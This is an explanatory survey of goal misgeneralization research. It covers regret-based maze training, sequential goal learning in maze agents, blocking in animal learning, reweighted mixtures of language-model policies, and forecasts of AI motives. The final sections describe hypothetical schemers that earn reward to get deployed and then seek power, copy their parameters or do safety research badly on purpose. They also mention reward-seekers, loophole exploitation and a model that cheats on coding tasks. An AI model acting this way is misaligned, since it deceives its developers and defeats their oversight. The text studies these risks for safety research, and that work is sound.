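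1. In every distinguishing situation, let the policy pursue the proxy in a way that costs more than C. In all other situations, let it pursue the proxy in any perfect way.
2. In training, it loses at most 1 in the distinguishing situations and nothing in the others. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε.
3. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of situations and nothing in the others. Its average loss is therefore more than βC.

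If α = 0.01, β = 0.9, C = 0.8 and the slack is 0.01, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment. If the best possible average is 1 in both environments, the policy scores at least 0.99 in training and less than 0.28 in deployment.

The theorem shows only that this failure is possible. Training can also accept a slightly higher-scoring policy that goes to the cheese. The policy that training produces depends partly on the network's bias toward some cues over others, which the theorem doesn't model.

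A similar calculation shows when distinguishing situations are common enough to matter. A policy that training accepts loses at most ε on average over all situations, so its average loss in the distinguishing ones is at most ε/α. With a slack of 0.01, the limits are:

| Share of distinguishing situations in training | Largest possible average loss in them |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 1 (no limit) |
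| 2% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.02 |

A designer who knows the best possible reward can use this as a rough check. A model that earns 97% of it falls 3% short, so it could be pursuing any proxy that conflicts with the goal in no more than 3% of training situations. The limits in the table apply only to distinguishing situations like those in training. If the cheese was sometimes near the corner in training but is far away in deployment, the loss could exceed those limits.

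### Training against the worst regret

Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of situations. Training can instead minimize the worst-case regret. A program called the adversary picks the mix of situations on which the current policy has the highest regret, and the policy trains on that mix. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary will keep choosing those mazes until the mouse goes to the cheese.

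In the ideal case, this rules out goal misgeneralization. A policy that can see the whole maze could in principle act optimally in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of zero, the policy's regret is at most ε on every mix the adversary could have chosen, including the deployment mix. With ε = 0.01, the policy loses at most 0.01 in deployment, however rare the distinguishing situations were in the original training mix. If the adversary can only find mixes whose regret is within 0.05 of the worst, the limit rises to 0.06.

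Using regret instead of the score matters because some mazes can't be solved. Suppose that 98% of mazes have the cheese in the corner, 1% have it elsewhere, and 1% have it behind solid walls. Ignoring the time the mouse takes, the results are:

| | Goes to the corner | Goes to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Worst score | 0 | 0 |
| Worst regret | 1 | 0 |

The average hardly distinguishes the two policies, and the worst score doesn't distinguish them at all, since neither policy can reach cheese behind solid walls. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) connects the three rows to old rules for deciding under ignorance. Laplace treated all possibilities as equally likely, Abraham Wald looked at the worst outcome, and Leonard Savage at the worst regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried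 adversaries that minimized the score, and under most training mixes about 80% of the mazes these adversaries stored had unreachable cheese. The resulting policies did badly even with the cheese in the corner.

The guarantee is weaker if the policy can't see everything. Suppose that in some dark mazes the cheese is behind one of two doors, and the mouse has time to open only one. The best it can do is choose at random, which leaves a regret of 0.5. The adversary will then keep choosing dark mazes over lit ones with a regret of 0.4, although the mouse could still improve in the lit ones. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) found that learning does stall in this way, and introduced a method that keeps improving the policy on the remaining levels.

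### How the practical methods build their levels

Calculating the worst regret over every possible maze is infeasible, so practical methods search for high-regret levels. Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent alongside the first and rewarded a level generator for the difference between their scores. An unsolvable level gives the generator no reward, because both agents fail. Such a generator was difficult to train, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two later methods that store promising levels.

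The simpler one is robust prioritized level replay, from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). It runs the current policy on random levels, without training on them, to estimate the regret. It stores the levels with the highest regret and trains the policy only on those. Jiang and colleagues found that training on less data gave better results, which fits their theory that random levels push the policy to do well in typical cases at the expense of the worst ones.

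The other method, ACCEL, comes from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). It also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the changed levels if their regret is high. This assumes that similar levels have similar regret, which is reasonable for most changes to the mouse's walls but not for changes to the cheese. If a mouse runs to the corner, moving the cheese one square out of the corner can raise its regret from zero to nearly one.

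In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiments, ACCEL's changes to mazes never moved the cheese out of the corner. But once it had randomly sampled a maze with the cheese elsewhere, it could fill its store with variations on that maze.

Both methods need an estimate of regret. One estimate is the mouse's best score so far in a maze minus its current average score there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the best possible score exactly, using the shortest path to the cheese. This calculation is possible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere.

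### Results in three maze tasks

The researchers trained policies on a 13-by-13 grid with the share of distinguishing mazes set to 0%, 100%, or a value from 0.001% to 10%. They tested each policy on 256 mazes from the distinguishing generator.

| Task | Most training mazes | Distinguishing mazes | Share at which ordinary training stopped misgeneralizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
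| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

When a smaller share of training levels separated the goals, the policies still did well in the usual mazes, and their scores on the proxy goal rose as their scores on the intended goal fell. This shows that they had learned the wrong goal rather than lost the ability to navigate. The 2% of levels that helped so much in CoinRun would not have been enough in two of these tasks.

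The failures did not come from a shortage of examples. The reported settings imply that ordinary training in the corner task covered roughly 1.5 million mazes. When 1% of the mazes had the cheese placed at random, the mouse trained on about 15,000 of these and still learned to go to the corner.

Regret-based training did much better. In the corner task, policies trained with either method went to the cheese when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, and some versions needed fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing mazes above zero, including one in 100,000. In nearly all cases, the adversaries presented distinguishing mazes much more often than random sampling would have.

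The search roughly doubled the training time, from 40 to 80 minutes in the two cheese tasks, but the extra time alone doesn't explain the improvement. In the dish task, the researchers gave ordinary training 7.5 times as many steps. The agent eventually learned to pursue the cheese when 0.1% of mazes were distinguishing, as one would expect if longer training reduces the slack. At lower shares, ordinary training still did worse than most regret-based methods had with the original number of steps.

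In the dish task, the threshold also depends heavily on the network's input. The researchers had deliberately included the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When they included each once, even ordinary training was fairly robust when very few training situations separated the goals. Adding copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to produce the proxy goal, while the regret-based methods did about as well as before. A 1% threshold in one task therefore doesn't reliably predict the threshold in another.

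If designers know what might change, the simplest remedy is to vary it in a good share of training situations. Searching for situations that distinguish the goals is more useful when designers don't know what those situations are. They don't need to guess that the mouse follows the corner, but the search has to be able to produce mazes with the cheese elsewhere. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese freely, it prevented misgeneralization even though the original training mix contained no distinguishing mazes. In another test, the distinguishing mazes had the cheese only in a region around the corner. Whatever the size of the region, ordinary training did badly when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, while regret-based training sometimes generalized to the whole maze.

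### When the regret estimate is wrong

In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from past scores. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing mazes, so the agent rarely gets a high score there by chance. Suppose it has opened one of three chests on every attempt. Ignoring time, its true regret is two chests, but the estimate is its best score minus its average, which is zero. If it has once opened three chests in an ordinary maze and averages two, the estimate there is one. ACCEL then stores the ordinary maze and fills its collection with variations on it.

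The same estimate could miss a mouse that pursues the corner perfectly. If the mouse gets the displaced cheese in one of twenty attempts, its estimated regret is about 0.95, but if it never gets the cheese, the estimate is zero. The method presumably worked in the cheese tasks because the mouse's moves were partly random, so it sometimes reached the cheese by accident.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way. Few random mazes require the agent to fetch the key first, and in those it rarely achieves the high score needed to estimate regret. The paper instead compares the agent's return with the highest return that its own predictions indicated along the way, which worked better than the older estimates in the experiments.

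It might also work well against proxies, because a mouse whose network predicts a reward in the corner would show a large gap when it found no reward there. But Mead and colleagues set the regret estimate to zero for any level the agent has never solved, to avoid unsolvable levels. This rule could discard the mazes in which a mouse always ignores the cheese. Their experiments didn't test for goal misgeneralization, so this remains a prediction.

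A similar problem could affect language models. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes regret as having the same purpose in building environments as "learnability" has in generating tasks. One measure of learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate, so it is highest when the model succeeds half the time. A model that always pursues the proxy never succeeds in the distinguishing situations, so this measure is zero there even though regret may be at its maximum.

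### Rare conflicts in ecological terms

For a mouse choosing between the corner and the cheese, α is roughly the share of mazes in which the two cues conflict in a way that affects the score. If that share is small, relying on the corner is nearly the best policy in training.

The regret adversary changes the policy's training environment. It picks mazes where the policy's current cue fails, and each one penalizes relying on that cue.

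### Rewards and access in larger systems

Adding or searching for distinguishing situations helps only if the reward is correct in them. In a maze, a program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. For large models, the check is often less reliable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes ZeroGUI, a system in which a model invents tasks for an agent that uses a computer and then estimates the reward from screenshots. A screenshot may not show whether the agent completed an unusual task or only appeared to.

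Searching could make such errors worse. Suppose the reward function has a loophole in one situation in 10,000. The agent would seldom encounter it in ordinary training. But a regret adversary searches for situations where the agent could earn much more reward than it currently does, so it might find the loophole and train the agent to exploit it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare cases and suggest developing methods that treat the intended goal as uncertain in those cases.

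The designers must also be able to create distinguishing situations before deployment. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the hardest version of this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI system has to reject catastrophically dangerous options, but nobody can safely test this by giving it a real opportunity to take them. If only a real opportunity would distinguish the goals, α is zero, and searching through safe training situations cannot raise it. Designers would then need another safeguard, such as a model that recognizes an unfamiliar situation and asks a person what to do.

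## Using the order of training to predict what is pursued

If training contains too few situations that separate two goals, rewards can't determine which one a model learns, but the model's earlier training may help predict it. Large models usually go through several rounds of training, and what a model learns in one round can affect what it learns in the next. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with agents that learned to seek one object in a maze and then, in most cases, another.

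### Red crosses and 276 pairs

Each agent saw a small maze as an image. It earned one point for reaching an object, such as a red cross, and lost a tenth of a point for each step that didn't reach it. There were 12 kinds of object, each a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. Every agent's training was ambiguous. For example, an agent trained only on red crosses would earn the same reward whether it learned to go to red things or to crosses.

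Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects for another 3 million steps. This gave them 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. They later trained 190 more in mazes with a worthless second object, called a distractor, for a total of 298.

Each test put an agent in a maze with two objects and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. The tests added a new color and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. Each agent had 100 runs with each pair.

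The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had never rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between objects.

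### What the agents preferred

Some features influenced generalization more than others. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses of any color to red objects of any shape, but an agent trained on red diamonds mostly went for red objects. On average, shape mattered more than color. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, the color of the walls, was the weakest. Brown and Young call this influence salience, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability.

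Early values also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still sought out blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for either. Agents trained on a wider variety of features pursued more kinds of objects.

If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the feature introduced in the second stage. After training on red diamonds and then red crosses, an agent valued red highly but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

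The training curves suggest why. Rewards often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. Sometimes they didn't drop at all, because the agent was already attracted to a feature of the new goal. An agent that is attracted to red will find a red cross without paying attention to its shape. A designer can watch for high rewards at the start of a new round of training, since they may mean that the round is teaching the model little about the new goal.

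### Blocking

Animals show a similar effect. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026) gives the example of a squirrel looking for fallen fruit under a tree that smells only in some seasons. If the squirrel first finds the tree when it has no smell, it learns to recognize the tree by its shape. When the smell returns, the squirrel keeps relying on shape and learns little about the smell, even though the smell is more salient. Psychologists call this blocking, and Leon Kamin's experiments made it famous.

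Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking in 1972 with a formula for how much one cue's strength changes each time a reward follows it:

change in V = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is how strongly the animal associates the cue with the reward, and λ is the maximum strength the reward can support. ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α and β are learning rates for the cue and the reward. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024), the important change from earlier theories is that the error in parentheses is calculated once for all the cues together. If λ is 1 and the shape already has a strength of 1, the error is zero and the smell gains no strength.

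The formula also predicts that rewards can weaken a cue. Suppose an animal has learned two cues separately, each with a strength of 1. When the two appear together, they predict a reward of 2, so if the usual reward of 1 follows, both lose strength. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) describes an experiment by Rescorla that confirmed this. It also lists results the formula gets wrong. For example, after an animal has learned two cues together, rewarding one of them alone can weaken the animal's response to the other. The formula can't explain this because it changes the strength only of cues that are present.

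Psychologists also disagree about how reliable blocking is. Maes and colleagues failed to find it in 15 experiments. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, attributes this partly to the choice of stimuli and to reliance on a single control procedure. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* (2025) describes another reply, that newer theories predict little or no blocking between similar cues. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* (2016) found robust blocking in mice, but a visual cue had to be trained for a long time before it could block another. The dispute matters less for the maze agents, because Brown and Young observed the effect in them directly, but it is a reason to check whether the effect depends on how similar the features are and how long the first stage lasted.

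### The projection formula

Brown and Young's model, which they call latent policy gradients, is close to the Rescorla–Wagner theory. It describes an agent by ten numbers, one for each color and shape, instead of the 4.8 million parameters of its network. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. If an object of value v is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

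e^v / (1 + e^v)

The model simulates training by changing the ten numbers in whatever direction makes reaching the goal more likely. It also includes a bonus for randomness, with strength τ, which allows for agents that don't learn their task perfectly. The two pressures balance when the goal's value is 1/τ, so this is the target value at which learning stops. If training continues to that point, the numbers w change to

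w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ·Sw_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

Here φ marks which features the goal has, and S is a table of saliences that also lets training on one feature affect another. The part in parentheses is the gap between the target and the goal's current value, like the error in the Rescorla–Wagner formula. Many combinations of feature values would give the goal its target value, and training moves the agent to the nearest one, so the update is geometrically a projection.

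If all features are equally salient and don't affect one another, S drops out. A goal has two features, so each changes by

(target − current value of the goal) / 2

Suppose the target is 4 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red cross closes a gap of 4, so red and cross each rise to 2. A red ring is then worth 2 because it is red. Training on it closes the remaining gap of 2, so red rises to 3 and ring to 1. Cross stays at 2 because the new goal doesn't include it.

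| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Red cross, then black ring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The model predicts that an agent trained on the red cross and then the red ring will prefer the old cross (5) to its current goal, the ring (4), and choose the cross about 73% of the time. This is because training on the ring made red more valuable, and the cross is red too. A designer who tested the agent only in mazes with a red ring would see it perform well and have no sign of this preference.

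The goals in the last row share no features, so reversing their order would give the same values. This agrees with what Brown and Young found. The agent should also value a black cross as much as either of its goals, even though it never trained on one. This may be why agents trained on more features pursued more objects.

The example exaggerates the target. Brown and Young's fitted value of τ was 0.698, which gives a target of about 1.4. Their features also started below zero and differed in salience. With all their fitted parameters, the formula still ranks the red cross above the red ring, 2.2 to 1.4. The fitted saliences also account for the difference between crosses and diamonds. The shape gets about two thirds of the increase in value when an agent trains on a red cross, but less than half when it trains on a red diamond.

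### Predicting agents with unfamiliar training

Brown and Young used one set of 57 parameters for all the agents and tested whether it could predict the choices of agents left out of the fitting. In two harder tests, the left-out agents had gone through a different kind of training. The table gives the average divergence between predicted and observed probabilities, where zero is a perfect prediction.

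| Model | Random agents left out | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Even when fitted only to one-stage agents, the model did well on two-stage agents. When fitted to all the data, it correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 88% of pairs that weren't near-ties, or 79% when Brown and Young left out the runs that reached neither object. Its error on those data was 0.151, and no model that simply adds up feature values could have had an error below 0.125.

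Ignoring the earlier goal made the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order hardly mattered. In the example with the red cross and the red ring, a model that treats the two stages as simultaneous gives both objects a value of 4 and wrongly predicts no preference. But only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors had goals that, like these, shared exactly one feature. The other agents had goals that were identical or had nothing in common, and for them the simple formula predicts no effect of order. A list of everything a model has been trained to pursue is therefore more useful to a designer than the exact sequence, unless the goals partly overlap.

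The study covers one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two training stages. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so chance differences between runs could affect any single case, though they would affect the averages less. The model also assumes that feature values add up, which may fail for goals like "red crosses but not other red things". Brown and Young acknowledge that much longer training might weaken the influence of salience and early values.

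### Which mazes to use first

We can apply the formula to the mouse if we treat "in the corner" and "looks like cheese" as two features of a square. This is an analogy, and nobody has tested the prediction.

Suppose the mouse first trains with the cheese on random squares, so that the look of cheese reaches the target of 4. The designers then move the cheese to the corner for the rest of training. Because the look of cheese already gives the goal its target value, it blocks the corner from gaining any.

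If the order is reversed, both features rise to 2 in the corner mazes. In the random mazes, the look of cheese then rises to 4, while the corner stays at 2. If the corner is nine times as salient as the look of cheese, it gets 3.6 of the first 4 points and the cheese gets 0.4. After the second stage, the corner is still at 3.6 and the cheese is at 4, so the mouse would still often run to an empty corner. The calculation leaves out the time the mouse loses by doing this, which would lower the corner's value somewhat.

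If the prediction holds, designers with a limited number of distinguishing situations should use them early in training. They could test the prediction by training two mice on the same mazes in opposite orders.

### Early preferences in language models

It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to language models. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* (2026), a research agenda in which the same researchers build on the maze study, states that nobody has directly shown that one can predict a language model's values from its training in this way.

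Some evidence suggests that early preferences can persist. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. They varied the share of Democratic answers from 0 to 100%, which produced eleven models with very different leanings. They then trained each model further and looked for the mix of answers that would make it neutral.

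The result depended on the training method. When the models learned by imitating answers, a roughly balanced mix made all eleven neutral, whatever their initial leaning. When they learned from pairs of better and worse answers, a balanced mix left them close to where they had started, and the most partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, some of the models could not be made neutral with any mix.

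GRPO has a model produce several answers and compares their rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that the model has little to learn from if those answers are nearly all the same. This resembles blocking, since an established preference removes the error from which the model would learn something else. But imitation easily overwrote the early preferences, so they don't persist under every kind of training.

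### Alice and Bob

A later round of training can also change which of several existing behaviors a model shows. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models to demonstrate this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of easy multiple-choice science questions, using the same questions under both labels.

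They then trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either label.

Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A then rewarded correct answers, regardless of which name the model used. The model became Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy on questions labeled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, about the original model's accuracy before any of this training. On the same questions labeled B, its accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

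The same thing happened in three other models. In one of them, which had 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under one label and fell from 44% to zero under the other. It also happened without labels, when the two kinds of questions came from different tests. In another version, the characters had no names but reasoned in different languages. Rewarding correct answers on B made the model reason in Chinese on nearly all questions, and its accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11%.

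The model was still answering the same questions correctly under the other label, though someone who saw only the zero might conclude that it had lost an ability.

### How rewards reweight a mixture

Barzdukas and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model in which the policies stay fixed and training changes only how often each one is used. If policy i has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward of rᵢ in training, the mixture earns

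R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each weight depends on an adjustable number ηᵢ and is proportional to e^ηᵢ. Training by gradient ascent, which follows the direction of fastest improvement, changes that number at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

A policy's number rises when the policy earns more than the average and falls when it earns less. A policy whose number is rising can still lose weight if another policy's number rises faster. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a weight of 0.5, and Alice earns 0.6 on questions labeled A while Bob earns 0. The average is 0.3, so Alice's number rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight. The calculation never uses rewards on questions labeled B.

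They also proved that if two policies tie for the highest reward and one starts with more weight, its lead grows as training eliminates the worse policies. This result matters more for goal misgeneralization because the intended goal and the proxy may earn the same reward in training. For example, a mouse might start training by seeking the corner in half its runs, seeking the cheese in a quarter and wandering in the rest. If the cheese is always in the corner, the first two policies earn the same reward, and corner-seeking extends its lead as training eliminates the wandering.

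| | Start | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 50% | 70% |
| Goes to the cheese | 25% | 23% |
| Wanders | 25% | 7% |

The corner policy began with twice the weight of the cheese policy and now has three times as much, although both earned the same reward. Whatever gave the corner policy its larger starting weight, such as an easier cue or an earlier round of training, determined which policy is more common.

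The growing lead depends on how training updates the weights. Under the natural gradient, another standard method, the worse policies still disappear, but the ratio between the tied ones stays at two to one. If every policy earns the same reward from the start, neither method changes the weights. In each case the starting weights affect the result, and the rewards can't correct them.

### What an artificial mixture can show

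Barzdukas and colleagues call their models existence proofs. The models show that training can raise rewards on one set of tasks while destroying performance on another that requires the same ability, without any planning or intention to deceive. The models can't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers themselves put both characters into the models and tied good behavior under one label to refusal under the other.

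The maze agents' goals were not tied together in this way. An agent could learn to seek red crosses and still keep some tendency to seek blue diamonds, and it usually did. Whether new training adds to old behavior or replaces it probably depends on whether the network represents the two as separate features or as parts of one policy.

In another language experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labeled questions with years and trained a model to imitate three characters, who answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. At first the model mostly behaved like the 2024 character. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 character dominant, and further training on 2026 questions made the 2026 character dominant. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. The experiment illustrates how developers could keep correcting a model on recent tasks and still have it fail on the next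 ones. But the setup is artificial in that none of the three characters answered 2027 questions, so reweighting them could not have produced a model that did. A real model might contain a policy that works in every year, or training might create one.

A designer who suspects such a mixture can train a copy of the model on one kind of task and measure its accuracy on another before and after. If accuracy falls, the designer can then give the copy a few examples of the second task. A quick recovery would suggest that the ability was still there and that training had selected a policy that didn't use it. (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris have proposed a broader account of how training selects motivations in advanced models, and Barzdukas and colleagues regard their own mechanism as a special case of it.)

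## Forecasting the motivations of highly capable models

A mouse trained in mazes can learn few goals, because the mazes contain little besides walls, corners and cheese. A model that writes software, operates a computer and has read about how companies train AI could learn many more. It might pursue each of the things its training rewarded, the reward itself, or something else that earning reward would help it get, and its training scores could be the same in all three cases. Some researchers try to predict which goals a model will pursue by asking which motives training selects, while others ask which characters the model has already learned from human writing.

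### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) treat a model's behavior as the combined effect of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns that cause well-rewarded actions. They define a motivation as a pattern that favors whichever actions the model expects to lead to a particular outcome. Like the definitions of goal misgeneralization, this is a way to predict behavior and does not specify how the network works inside.

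To forecast a model's motives, one works out what each candidate motive would make the model do in training and how much reward that would earn, then allows for other reasons why some motives are more likely than others. The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases its program passes plus another model's rating of the answer. Here are invented numbers for a task with ratings of up to 5 and ten test cases, one of which is faulty, so correct code fails it.

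| Motive | Tests passed | Rating | Reward | Likely behavior in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write correct code, as intended | 9 | 4 | 13 | Writes correct code |
| Earn reward | 10 | 5 | 15 | Does what training would have rewarded |
| Gain lasting power | 10 | 5 | 15 | Looks for power beyond the task |
| Pass any test, and please any rater | 10 | 5 | 15 | Depends on the situation |

Mallen and Shlegeris use "fitness-seeking" for both seeking reward and seeking influence in deployment. Developers can tell the two apart with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer high reward for harmful behavior. A reward-seeker accepts even if it expects the developers to remove the behavior afterwards, while an influence-seeker declines because accepting would put its influence at risk. It is unclear what a reward-seeker does once rewards stop, but it may continue to follow local incentives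 because it can't rule out that it is still in training. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore consider fitness-seekers comparatively controllable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward and several of its close relatives are natural goals for a model because they are simple and require no unnecessary reasoning.

A schemer wants something that its influence would help bring about, such as a future with more paperclips, and it earns reward in order to be deployed. We can predict that it will then try to gain long-term power, even without knowing its exact goal, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. However, a schemer may be tempted to copy its parameters to another computer or deliberately do poor safety research, and developers who notice will train the motive away.

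The last row of the table describes a patchwork of narrow motives that together earn full reward, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a "kludge". It can include fixed habits as well as goals. Anthropic researchers have produced a fairly natural example, a model that cheats on coding tasks but behaves well in chat. No general forecast is possible for patchworks, because one might behave in deployment much as it did in training and another might contain a motive that becomes dangerous when an opportunity arises.

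The intended motive earns two points less than the others because the reward is flawed. If the developers fixed the faulty test and the rater couldn't be fooled, all four motives would earn the maximum. Goal misgeneralization arises in this second case.

### Priors over motives

Reward alone can't distinguish between motives that earn equal reward, and training may stop before it has eliminated those that earn less. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore combine selection with "implicit priors", which cover everything else that makes a motive more or less likely.

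A small calculation shows how the two interact. Suppose the intended motive starts with nine times the influence of reward-seeking, and that each motive's influence grows exponentially at a rate equal to its reward. After an amount of training t, the ratio between them is

9 × e^((13 − 15)t) = 9e^(−2t)

The two motivations have equal influence at t = 1.1, but at t = 3 reward-seeking has about 45 times as much influence as the other. A forecaster therefore needs to know how strongly training selects, as well as what it selects for.

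Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is one source of priors. Mallen and Shlegeris think many models at the end of 2025 finished reinforcement learning without picking up some cheats that would have earned reward, because the models had never tried them. Simplicity may favor fitness-seeking and scheming, since a single motive can cover every situation. Speed may favor patchworks, because acting on a local habit takes less computation than reasoning about reward. A schemer's goal may also weaken if its only effect during training is to make the model earn reward.

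The most disputed prior is a counting argument. Many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, but only a few count as fitness-seeking, so schemers seem more likely. One reader replied that the argument is invalid unless it accounts for which solutions neural networks tend to learn. For example, if the mouse's mazes never have exactly 37 walls, the rule "go to the corner unless the maze has exactly 37 walls" fits them. Countless similar rules fit too, but their number is no reason to expect the mouse to learn one.

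Another reader thought the prior deserved more attention than the three categories, because the first dangerously capable models will probably be far from optimal at earning reward. The reader added that each category could include both well-behaved and badly behaved models. Mallen partly agreed but replied that schemers are much more dangerous than fitness-seekers, whose unwanted preferences are likely to be more limited in scope and time.

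### Whether patchworks survive new tasks

As a model becomes more capable, a general motive could replace its patchwork of heuristics. When the model meets a new kind of task, its old heuristics may not earn much reward. If it can already work out which actions would earn more, training will strengthen the part of it that pursues reward directly. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with how language models learn general patterns in text. These patterns apply in more places than a memorized passage, so training strengthens them more often.

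A reward-seeker's advantage over a patchwork of habits depends on how varied the incentives in training are. Suppose the patchwork makes 1,000 poor attempts at each new kind of task before training adds a suitable habit, while the reward-seeker does well immediately. With five kinds of task and a million attempts at each, the patchwork does poorly on 5,000 of five million attempts, or 0.1%. With 10,000 kinds and 500 attempts at each, it does poorly on all of them.

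Mallen and Shlegeris find it quite plausible that real training is closer to the first case. Developers may use thousands of tasks but only a handful of reward functions, such as one rating model and a set of test cases. One motive per reward function would then be enough. The comparison with text is also weak in one respect, because general patterns don't always displace specific ones. A reader noted that larger language models seem to memorize a growing share of their training documents word for word.

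*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) calls a patchwork an "if-else compromise" and gives the example of a company that maximizes profit until a disaster strikes right outside its offices. If the company were always balancing profit and disaster relief, it would also donate to relief elsewhere, but it doesn't.

Kokotajlo and two other forecasters estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in Agent-3, an imagined AI system able to do a research engineer's job. A system can have several goals, so the estimates needn't add up to 100%. The forecasters gave 80, 90 and 80% to if-else compromises, in which the system's goals depend on context; 50, 80 and 50% to goals that were only correlated with reward in training; and 50, 5 and 20% to reward itself. All three had thought about the system at length and agreed that if-else compromises were likely, but their estimates for reward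 differed by as much as a factor of ten.

### Reflection

A capable model might also change its motives by reflecting on them. Oliver Habryka commented that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, which he expected to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. Mallen later agreed that this was an important omission and wrote that reflection might even be the dominant cause of those motives. He added that ideas may spread among copies of a model much as human culture does, so that motives continue to change during deployment.

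Reflection could turn a patchwork of motivations into something more general. In *ricraz's shortform*, Richard Ngo gives the example of people whose ordinary concern for others develops into utilitarianism, the view that one should always maximize total welfare. The result is hard to predict from the original concerns. Kokotajlo notes that two friends with nearly the same values can disagree strongly about strange cases in a philosophy class, and that one student might answer differently if they had seen a different film the night before.

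Forecasts based on training rewards could be seriously wrong if a model's motives change through reasoning that training never scored. The model may end up with a motive that was not among those that earned equal reward in training. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and Mallen observed in 2026 that models still tended to fail over very long stretches of work.

### Characters learned from text

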